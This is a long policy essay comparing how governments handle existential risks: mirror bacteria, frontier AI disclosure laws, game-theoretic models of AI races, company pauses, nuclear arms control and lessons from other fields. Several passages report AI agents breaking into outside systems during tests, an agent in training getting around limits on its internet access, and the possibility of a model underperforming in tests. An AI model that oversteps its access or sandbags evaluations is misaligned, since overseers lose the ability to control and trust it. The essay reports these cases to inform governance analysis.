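According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, early enthusiasts thought a mirror organism would be safe because it could not interact with other life. In December 2024, a group of scientists argued in *Science* that this property could make it catastrophic. Viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, predators might be unable to digest it, and immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. Researchers who presented the case to the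 US National Academies thought new drugs might help some patients but could not plausibly protect ecosystems.

The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence removes the concern, and that funders stop supporting research with that goal, but that work on mirror molecules continue. Some of those who warned against mirror life had a professional interest in creating it. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two researchers who had begun work on mirror cells explain that they changed their minds when they learned how deadly the bacteria might be. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for the warning, though the biology remains just as uncertain.

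The evidence on the risks of mirror life is largely extrapolated from known biology. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by participants in a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, acknowledges that nobody can confirm some of the worst risks without creating the organism. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that experts convened by the British government reached a similar conclusion. This is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma, since the scientists want to prevent the experiment that would settle the question.

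In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that nearly everyone agrees with the title's judgement. Japanese scientists have been less sure. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki et al., 2026) reports on two meetings in Japan. At one, a conference on building synthetic cells, most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells if researchers could control them, for example by making them fragile.

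At the other meeting, the biologist Chikara Furusawa argued that a mirror bacterium unable to make certain essential nutrients would probably die out before it evolved to make them, partly because it could not acquire genes from natural life. His argument is reassuring about deliberately weakened designs but applies less to a robust one, and speakers in Japan acknowledged that somebody might upgrade a fragile cell. The audiences also included many people whose research a ban could affect.

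Imperiale and Casadevall note that animals can make antibodies against some mirror amino acids found in certain natural bacteria, but doubt that this would be enough protection. Mirror molecules largely pass their three-question test, but mirror organisms fail it. Researchers could look for safer ways to produce the molecules. The most secure laboratories are impractical for industrial production, and even a remote chance of escape matters if it could lead to an existential catastrophe.

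Official bodies responded quickly to a hazard that may be decades away. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers described the risks as extraordinarily high. A UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. In July 2026 the U.S. government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

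The American rule leaves gaps. It does not prohibit purely computer-based design unless it involves foreign entities on an official list of concern. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work will require legislation. The Straits Times notes that no binding global prohibition exists. One wealthy private laboratory could therefore proceed, which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

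Researchers have given up little so far by holding back, because no laboratory can yet build a mirror bacterium. The main loss would be a cheap way to mass-produce mirror molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and can make longer-lasting drugs. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, is already on the market and is made without mirror cells. Some participants in Japan also thought that a mirror version of a cell's protein-making machinery, without the rest of the cell, could provide many of the benefits.

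Governments would give up more if they also restricted earlier steps toward mirror life. Scientists disagree about how early the restrictions should begin, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to identify which research to restrict. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled non-living components into a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but this kind of progress brings one closer and gives more people a stake in techniques that a ban might cover.

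Kalra and colleagues argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists. They think rules that tighten as evidence accumulates would offer little protection, because there are few reliable early signs and rules adopted after the first success might come too late. They also want the United States to commit to not creating mirror life, even if it suspects others are trying to.

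### Laws for advanced AI

Advanced AI is already in wide use, so governments can no longer regulate it from the start. They also know much less about it than the companies that build it. A developer knows what its models did in tests, which safeguards failed and what it plans to release, while officials often know only what the developer chooses to publish. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on an international scientific report that calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to harm.

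By late 2026, three American states and the European Union had responded mainly by requiring developers to share information.

| Jurisdiction | What large developers must provide | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | state officials, helped by protected whistleblowers |
| New York | published safety frameworks and incident reports | a new state office |
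| Illinois | safety disclosures | outside auditors |
| European Union | technical documents, risk assessments and incident reports | the European Commission, which can also test models |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million. The fine gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less in them.

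Developers must also regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the AI break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois requires audits, which let auditors compare a company's public account with its unpublished records. The quality of an audit depends on the auditor's independence and the standard applied, and Xavier notes that AI safety standards are still incomplete.

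The EU can do more than require disclosure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These powers depend less on the developer's honesty than disclosure does, but officials need enough expertise to know what to look for. Independent researchers could supply some of that expertise. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests legal protection for those who look for dangers.

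These laws cover models based partly on the amount of computing used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Regulators can apply such a threshold before anyone knows what the model can do. But Xavier points out that many recent improvements came from work done after the main training, or from letting a model compute for longer on each problem, so a model below the threshold could be more dangerous than one above it. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission add models below its threshold.

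A rule triggered by measured capabilities would address the danger more directly. For example, a government might require developers to restrict access to a model if tests show it could help a novice make a biological weapon, until an independent review finds the safeguards adequate. People who disagree about when AI will become that capable can still agree on the rule, since it restricts nobody until tests find that capability. California requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use, but lets them choose the thresholds.

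Capability triggers work only if tests detect the dangerous ability before it does harm. That is plausible for AI systems that improve step by step, but much less plausible for a mirror bacterium, because the first clear sign of danger might be the organism itself. Xavier can therefore be right to favour adaptive rules for AI while Kalra and colleagues are right to reject them for mirror life. The case for relying on triggers would be weaker if AI capability jumped suddenly, or if a model performed worse in tests than it could.

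In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The government could build this capacity without using it. Doing so would follow Collingridge's advice, because a government that is able to slow a technology can wait to learn more before deciding whether to slow it.

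### The case against early regulation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "soft law", meaning informal standards, codes and guidance without the full force of legislation. He argues on the Technology Liberation Front blog that soft law adapts to new circumstances faster than statutes can. He also complains that people call too many things existential risks. Social media may threaten privacy, for example, but it does not threaten human survival, and a government that treats every danger as existential cannot set priorities.

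Thierer makes an exception for real existential threats, which he thinks still need hard law. His disagreement with people who study existential risk is therefore mostly about which technologies qualify. His point about priorities is also a reason to prefer a narrow ban on creating mirror bacteria to broad restrictions on synthetic biology.

Soft law has a mixed record. It worked at Asilomar, where a major funder then made the scientists' recommendations conditions of its grants. It failed in 2023, when an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest experiments for six months. Development intensified instead, as a speaker observed at one of the meetings described by Fujiwara and colleagues. Voluntary codes are particularly weak when companies fear falling behind their rivals, or when a single defector could cause the catastrophe.

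A more serious objection is that early regulation can delay or prevent a technology's benefits. Beckstead and Ord themselves start from technology's benefits, noting that average British incomes rose more than sevenfold in 150 years and life expectancy doubled. Regulation that had delayed much of that progress would have done great harm. The biotechnologist Wataru Aoki argued at the Japanese meetings that people can easily imagine a new technology's risks but understand its benefits only as it develops, so early comparisons tend to favour prohibition.

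Suppose a ban delays a medical advance by five years, and the advance would have saved 10,000 lives a year, or 50,000 in total. In a world of 8 billion people, the ban would still save more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 160,000. Where the danger is credible, this is a strong reply to the objection that bans give up benefits, but it would justify banning almost anything if officials accepted speculative probabilities of that size. The objection is weakest against a ban on mirror bacteria, which would give up few benefits, and much stronger against a long halt to AI research.

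Benefits can be lost when a rule covers more than the extreme cases. American policy on risky biology, for example, also prohibits federal funding for many experiments that make ordinary pathogens more dangerous. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports specialists' concern that this could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Early rules may also become outdated as the technology changes. Previous American oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), and a mirror bacterium would not have been on it. The new policy instead defines high-risk research by what an experiment could lead to. This definition should stay relevant longer, but it is vaguer, because scientists have to judge the consequences of work they have not yet done.

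Participants in Japan warned that rules can become entrenched too, citing restrictions on genetic modification. Europe's strict rules on genetically modified crops have lasted for decades, but NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years, and the United States replaced its 2024 policy on risky biology in 2026. A fixed expiry date would force legislators to reconsider an AI law as the technology changes, but it would be a poor way to end a ban on mirror bacteria because the danger does not fade with time. That ban could instead end when evidence meets a standard set in advance, such as experiments with mirror molecules showing that immune systems could cope with the whole organism.

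## Races that reward taking risks

A safety rule puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals ignore it. A careful developer may lose the race to a careless one and then be harmed by an accident the careless one causes. Fear of this outcome leads each competitor to cut back on safety.

These races differ from free riding, where a country that pays for asteroid defence alone still gets a world that is safer from asteroids. In a race, a developer that takes precautions alone may gain no safety, because the precautions slow it down and somebody else's system arrives first. Such races also differ from ordinary arms races. When Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War, the danger they shared was war. A badly built German battleship endangered its own crew, not the British, whereas the work of developing a contagious bioweapon could harm everyone.

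Companies in ordinary industries also race. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX into service after Airbus began selling a more efficient rival, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. The risk of losing money and customers to a safer competitor discourages companies from sacrificing too much safety. In an existential accident, careful companies would lose as much as the one at fault, so their caution would give them no advantage.

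### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities describe each team:

- *Capability*, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with skimping on precautions.
- *Safety*, s, is the team's choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
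- *Enmity*, e, is how much the team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a safety slightly below s − d, which is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

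s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of at most 0.4 if it wants to stay ahead, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. The laggard never wins in this version, so all the danger comes from the leader cutting safety to stay ahead.

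Armstrong and colleagues also average over the possible capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

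Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team has reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak, or if it is leading and learns that a rival is close behind. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on μ and e. Policymakers could hardly keep AI developers completely ignorant, since developers publish test scores and sell their models.

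### Assumptions that change the result

In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. If k is capability minus safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and 77% if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model reproduces the d/e result. At lower values, cutting corners buys less, so states usually take fewer risks.

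Luck can also reverse the finding about information. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard and states that discover a narrow gap gain little from recklessness. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

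In the basic model, also, only the winner's safety affects the risk. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, its safety matters too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own care, so free riding and race dynamics make each other worse. With enmity of 0.5 and no information, giving both states equal influence over the risk cuts the safety each chooses by a quarter, unless they were already fully safe with effort to spare.

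Teams in these models choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger grows too great. When each finds out only after a delay, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops alone falls too far behind before its rival notices. Learning that a rival has stopped therefore makes a race easier to end, even though learning how capable the rival is can make the race worse.

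The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race to disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a follow-up model in which firms can slow down and speed up again as safety research advances. Suppose two equal firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, or by 10% if both kept to the pace of safety research, which carries no risk. If racing ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off keeping to that pace only if the risk is above about 10% a year. The threshold is so high because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Even above this threshold, each firm may still expect the other to race. Restraint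 is also harder to sustain in the model when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how the number of firms affects the race to AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when they have more competitors. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning. Giving firms more resources makes the outcome safer when the number of firms is below this threshold, but more dangerous when it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with very few developers.

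### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

The models differ on whether a bigger catastrophe makes states more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not, because the loss falls on both sides and cancels out when either compares its options. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a mutual pause is in each state's own interest if the loss is large enough.

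A simple example explains most of the disagreement. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 100, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if anybody races. A state that expects its rival to race faces an expected loss of 15 whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. If it expects its rival to stop, racing would create that expected loss for a gain of at most 1. The risk of catastrophe is therefore irrelevant to a state's choice only if the state thinks it cannot prevent the catastrophe. These payoffs make the race a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

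*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that governments care about relative power and fear immediate defeat more than a later loss of control. What governments value determines which game describes the real race, and their values may change. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising. These are weak evidence of what governments value, since voters who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous have not been asked to accept a Chinese or American lead.

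*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in races. It analysed 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more but added to the player's own chance of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%.

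Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. These null results answered the researchers' preregistered questions. In a later exploratory analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Setbacks harmed only the player who took the risks, so the experiment tested the fear of losing but not the risk of an accident that harms both players.

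### Pledges and pauses by AI companies

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the d/e formula predicts, since a company with no lead cannot slow down for safety without falling behind. The policy had already allowed Anthropic to lower required safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without them, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

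The narrower promise, to pause only while ahead, may be more honest, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to lose. But it also gives rivals less reason to slow down and a reason to catch up. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to moving carefully causes its competitors to do the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 after their own agents broke into outside systems during tests. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and use of its most capable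 models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic models, in which nobody ever stops. However, they were reactions to specific failures, and a company whose agents attack other people's computers has good commercial and legal reasons to stop and fix the problem. OpenAI's competitors did not pause when it did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company would judge its own readiness. Outsiders also had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements of what it had paused.

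Several company leaders say they would prefer a coordinated slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, asked the US government to help develop the means to enforce such an agreement. In September, Amodei publicly called for slowing development, and Fudenberg and Koh list Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who supported him.

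Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. In *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may want regulation because it reduces the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Reducing that pressure would also make the race safer, so regulation isn't harmful just because firms support it out of self-interest.

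Amodei's most concrete proposal was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. If evaluators are free to tell others what they find, they could confirm that a company had slowed down, which would be more useful than statements of support. They would be much less useful if they could only advise the company privately.

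The White House accord of 29 September also relies on voluntary promises. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might catch a company breaking its own procedures, but that would do little to end a race if the procedures let the company go as fast as it likes.

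### What made nuclear limits verifiable

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals during decades of intense hostility, which suggests that rivals can agree if they can check each other. Negotiators started with what they could count by satellite, so the 1972 SALT agreement limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes but not warheads. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the entire class, so finding a single missile would prove a violation. Inspectors also watched the gates of a missile factory in each country.

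New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They exchanged data twice a year, notified each other about changes to their forces, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it.

Cheating was also unlikely to be worthwhile. A country that hid 50 extra warheads would still face more than 1,000 on the other side, so inspectors only needed to detect large violations, which take years to prepare. A small secret advance in AI could matter much more if the first country to reach some level of capability gained a lasting advantage.

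Even so, nuclear arms control has been fragile. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. Missile silos were easier to open to inspection because satellites had already revealed their locations, so inspections gave away little more. An inspector in an AI laboratory, however, might see the methods behind the laboratory's lead.

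New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

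No treaty has replaced New START. The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Both can load stored warheads onto existing missiles, so either could exceed the old warhead limit without building new missiles. A promise to match the other side's restraint is hard to keep when neither country knows exactly how many warheads the other has deployed.

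### The United States and China

The closest AI equivalent to a missile silo is a large data centre, which is hard to hide and needs a lot of electricity. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips, and pause development from 2035 to 2040.

His model suggests that such a pause would get harder to maintain over time. In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years, a country that secretly restarted could catch up in less than six months.

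In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and monitoring then costs a country more than it gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These exact times depend on assumed payoffs and a fictional scenario, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more credible, and it implies that a treaty on AI development should also limit the growth in chips, because that growth makes cheating faster.

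The two governments are far from such a treaty. After a summit in September, they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing responded favourably, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the countries were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing models before release.

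Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a broader account in which Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The article also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

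By late November the dialogue had produced communication but no announced limit on development and no inspections. Communication is still useful, because a prompt explanation could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. An unwritten understanding about military decisions is much weaker, since the two sides may not agree on what they promised.

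### Falling behind, and talking about it

Some people think restraint is the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He wanted the United States to build a large lead, partly to gain time for safety work. The d/e formula partly supports his view. With enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the leader completely safe.

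Falling behind a reckless rival can also raise the total risk. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless rival's has a 50% chance. If the rival has a 20% chance of winning, the overall risk is 18%. If the careful developer then slows down, halving its risk but raising the rival's chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk rises to 32%. If slowing down raised the rival's chance only from 2% to 5%, the overall risk would instead fall from about 11% to 7%. Unilateral restraint therefore makes sense for a developer with a secure lead but can be dangerous in a close race. Gan similarly finds that some rules that make the leading country's AI safer can make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing.

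Both sides can make this argument, and each is likely to see the other as the reckless one. Trying to stay ahead can also increase hostility. If export controls double a country's lead but also double enmity, d/e does not change. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a bigger lead reduces risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones.

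Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Such talk makes rivals feel insecure, discourages them from cooperating, and gives each a reason to cut corners before the other does. AI companies in 2026 are plainly competing, but the warning is still a reason to ask for evidence when officials use a rival's supposed progress to justify taking risks.

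American officials badly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about how fast his factories made them. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

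## Which lessons from other fields carry over

People who study AI races cite the missile gap as a warning, and much other advice about existential risk relies on similar comparisons. Some advisers want governments to inspect AI developers the way arms inspectors check missile bases. Others want them to prepare for a nuclear winter the way coastal cities prepare for floods. The reasoning usually has three premises and a conclusion:

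1. A policy worked in another field because of some mechanism.
2. The mechanism depends on certain features of that field.
3. Existential risk shares those features.
4. So the policy would probably work for existential risk too.

The comparison supports the conclusion only if all three premises are true. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51% (0.8^3). If any premise is false, the policy might still work for another reason, but the comparison would be no evidence that it will.

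### Where the argument goes wrong

A policy can get credit for an outcome it did not cause. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed in January 2000, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few. The repairs probably prevented some failures, but nobody knows how many.

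Studying only successes makes researchers more likely to draw false lessons. Suppose eight of ten successful safety treaties had a determined politician behind them, but so did 32 of 40 failed attempts. Attempts then succeeded 20% of the time both with such a politician (8 of 40) and without one (2 of 10). A researcher who studied only the ten successes might conclude that a determined politician makes success more likely.

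Joris, a student at Erasmus University Rotterdam, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for examples of successful policy on extreme risks. Joris's working hypothesis was that small-scale versions of a disaster are the critical factor in that success. A commenter suggested also collecting cases in which governments faced an extreme risk and did nothing. Joris agreed but said the thesis was too limited in scope to include them. The omission matters especially for this hypothesis because governments have ignored plenty of small disasters, which a list of successes would leave out.

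A policy that worked in another field may have depended on a condition that nobody thought to mention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes how lawsuits eventually exposed what tobacco companies had known about smoking. A settlement in 1998 cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. The lawsuits worked because the harm was gradual and left behind claimants, courts and companies able to pay, none of which would remain after an engineered pandemic that ended civilisation.

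The remaining premise is hard to assess because existential risks differ so much. Satellites can count missile silos, and perhaps large data centres, but they can't spot a small laboratory growing a pathogen. A lesson from arms control may therefore apply to AI but not to engineered pandemics.

### Four criteria for borrowing

A feature of existential risk gives good grounds for borrowing from another field if the field meets four conditions:

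- *The same incentives.* The people whose behaviour has to change gain and lose in much the same way.
- *Many past cases with known outcomes.* One success may be luck, and an unfinished case cannot yet teach much.
- *Failures on record.* Without them, nobody can tell what the successes did differently.
- *No reliance on trial and error.* The policy can work without a full-scale failure to learn from.

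The table applies these conditions to the field that seems closest to each feature. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Feature | Closest field | Same incentives | Many known outcomes | Failures on record | No trial and error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmeasured probabilities | disaster and flood planning | mostly | yes | yes | partly |
| Shared protection | ozone treaty and disease eradication | depends on the risk | few | yes | mostly |
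| Later generations | climate policy and pensions | climate yes, pensions partly | pensions only | yes | partly |
| Emerging technology | biotechnology | partly | few | few | no |
| Races | arms control | yes, between states | some | yes | mostly |

Flood planners have long set standards for events that nobody has seen. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, Dutch experts recommended that the sea defences of central Holland withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years. They had less than a century of good tide records, so they had to extrapolate. Their successors can check the extrapolation against ordinary storms, so flood planning passes the last test only in part. Methods that don't need probabilities, such as robust decision making, transfer more easily.

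Disease eradication is a useful source of lessons because the successful smallpox campaign can be compared with failed ones. In 1969, the World Health Organization gave up its first campaign to eradicate malaria. Mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides, and there was no vaccine. Much of the difference between the two campaigns was therefore biological, which limits what governments can learn from smallpox about organising cooperation. The ozone treaty can't be compared with a failure in this way, because no earlier attempt to save the ozone layer had failed.

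Pension reform is easier to learn from than climate policy, though it is less like existential-risk policy. Dozens of countries have reformed their pensions, so researchers can see which reforms lasted, but many of the people who benefit already vote. Climate policy, like existential-risk policy, neglects people not yet born, but nobody will know for decades how well it has worked.

Biotechnology's lessons carry over least well, although the field looks most like existential risk. No visible failures followed the precautions adopted after the Asilomar conference, but nobody can tell whether the precautions worked or the danger never existed. Regulators then relaxed the rules by trial and error, as harmless experiments accumulated.

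Arms control is the field with the strongest case for borrowing lessons. Rival states face much the same incentives whether they are racing to build missiles or AI, and inspectors can find an illegal missile before anyone fires it. The Biological Weapons Convention is an instructive failure. It took effect in 1975 without any system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. The main weakness of arms control as a model is that successful agreements are rare. It is also a worse guide to races between companies in the same country, since a government can pass a law that binds them all.

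### Acting early, without feedback

If existential risk is special because failure is final, it would help to know whether anyone has solved a severe problem in advance without learning from failures along the way. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for such cases. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 candidates and rated them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how many years ahead people acted, how new and severe the threat was, and how little feedback they had. The researcher then took a weighted average of the ratings.

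The benchmark was Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea from Germany. He scored 7.24. None of the new cases scored higher, though Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria came close at 7.11. Asilomar scored about 5.7, near the average.

The cases fell short mostly on feedback and on the number of years in advance. The shortfall on years comes largely from the heavy weight AI Impacts gave that criterion, since the cases scored best on it before weighting. The shortfall on feedback is real, with an average rating of 3.8 (higher means less feedback) and no case above 7. Even people who seemed to have nothing to learn from usually found something. Planners in New Orleans could study earlier hurricanes before Katrina, and the Swiss army could watch other countries' wars before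 it fortified the Alps.

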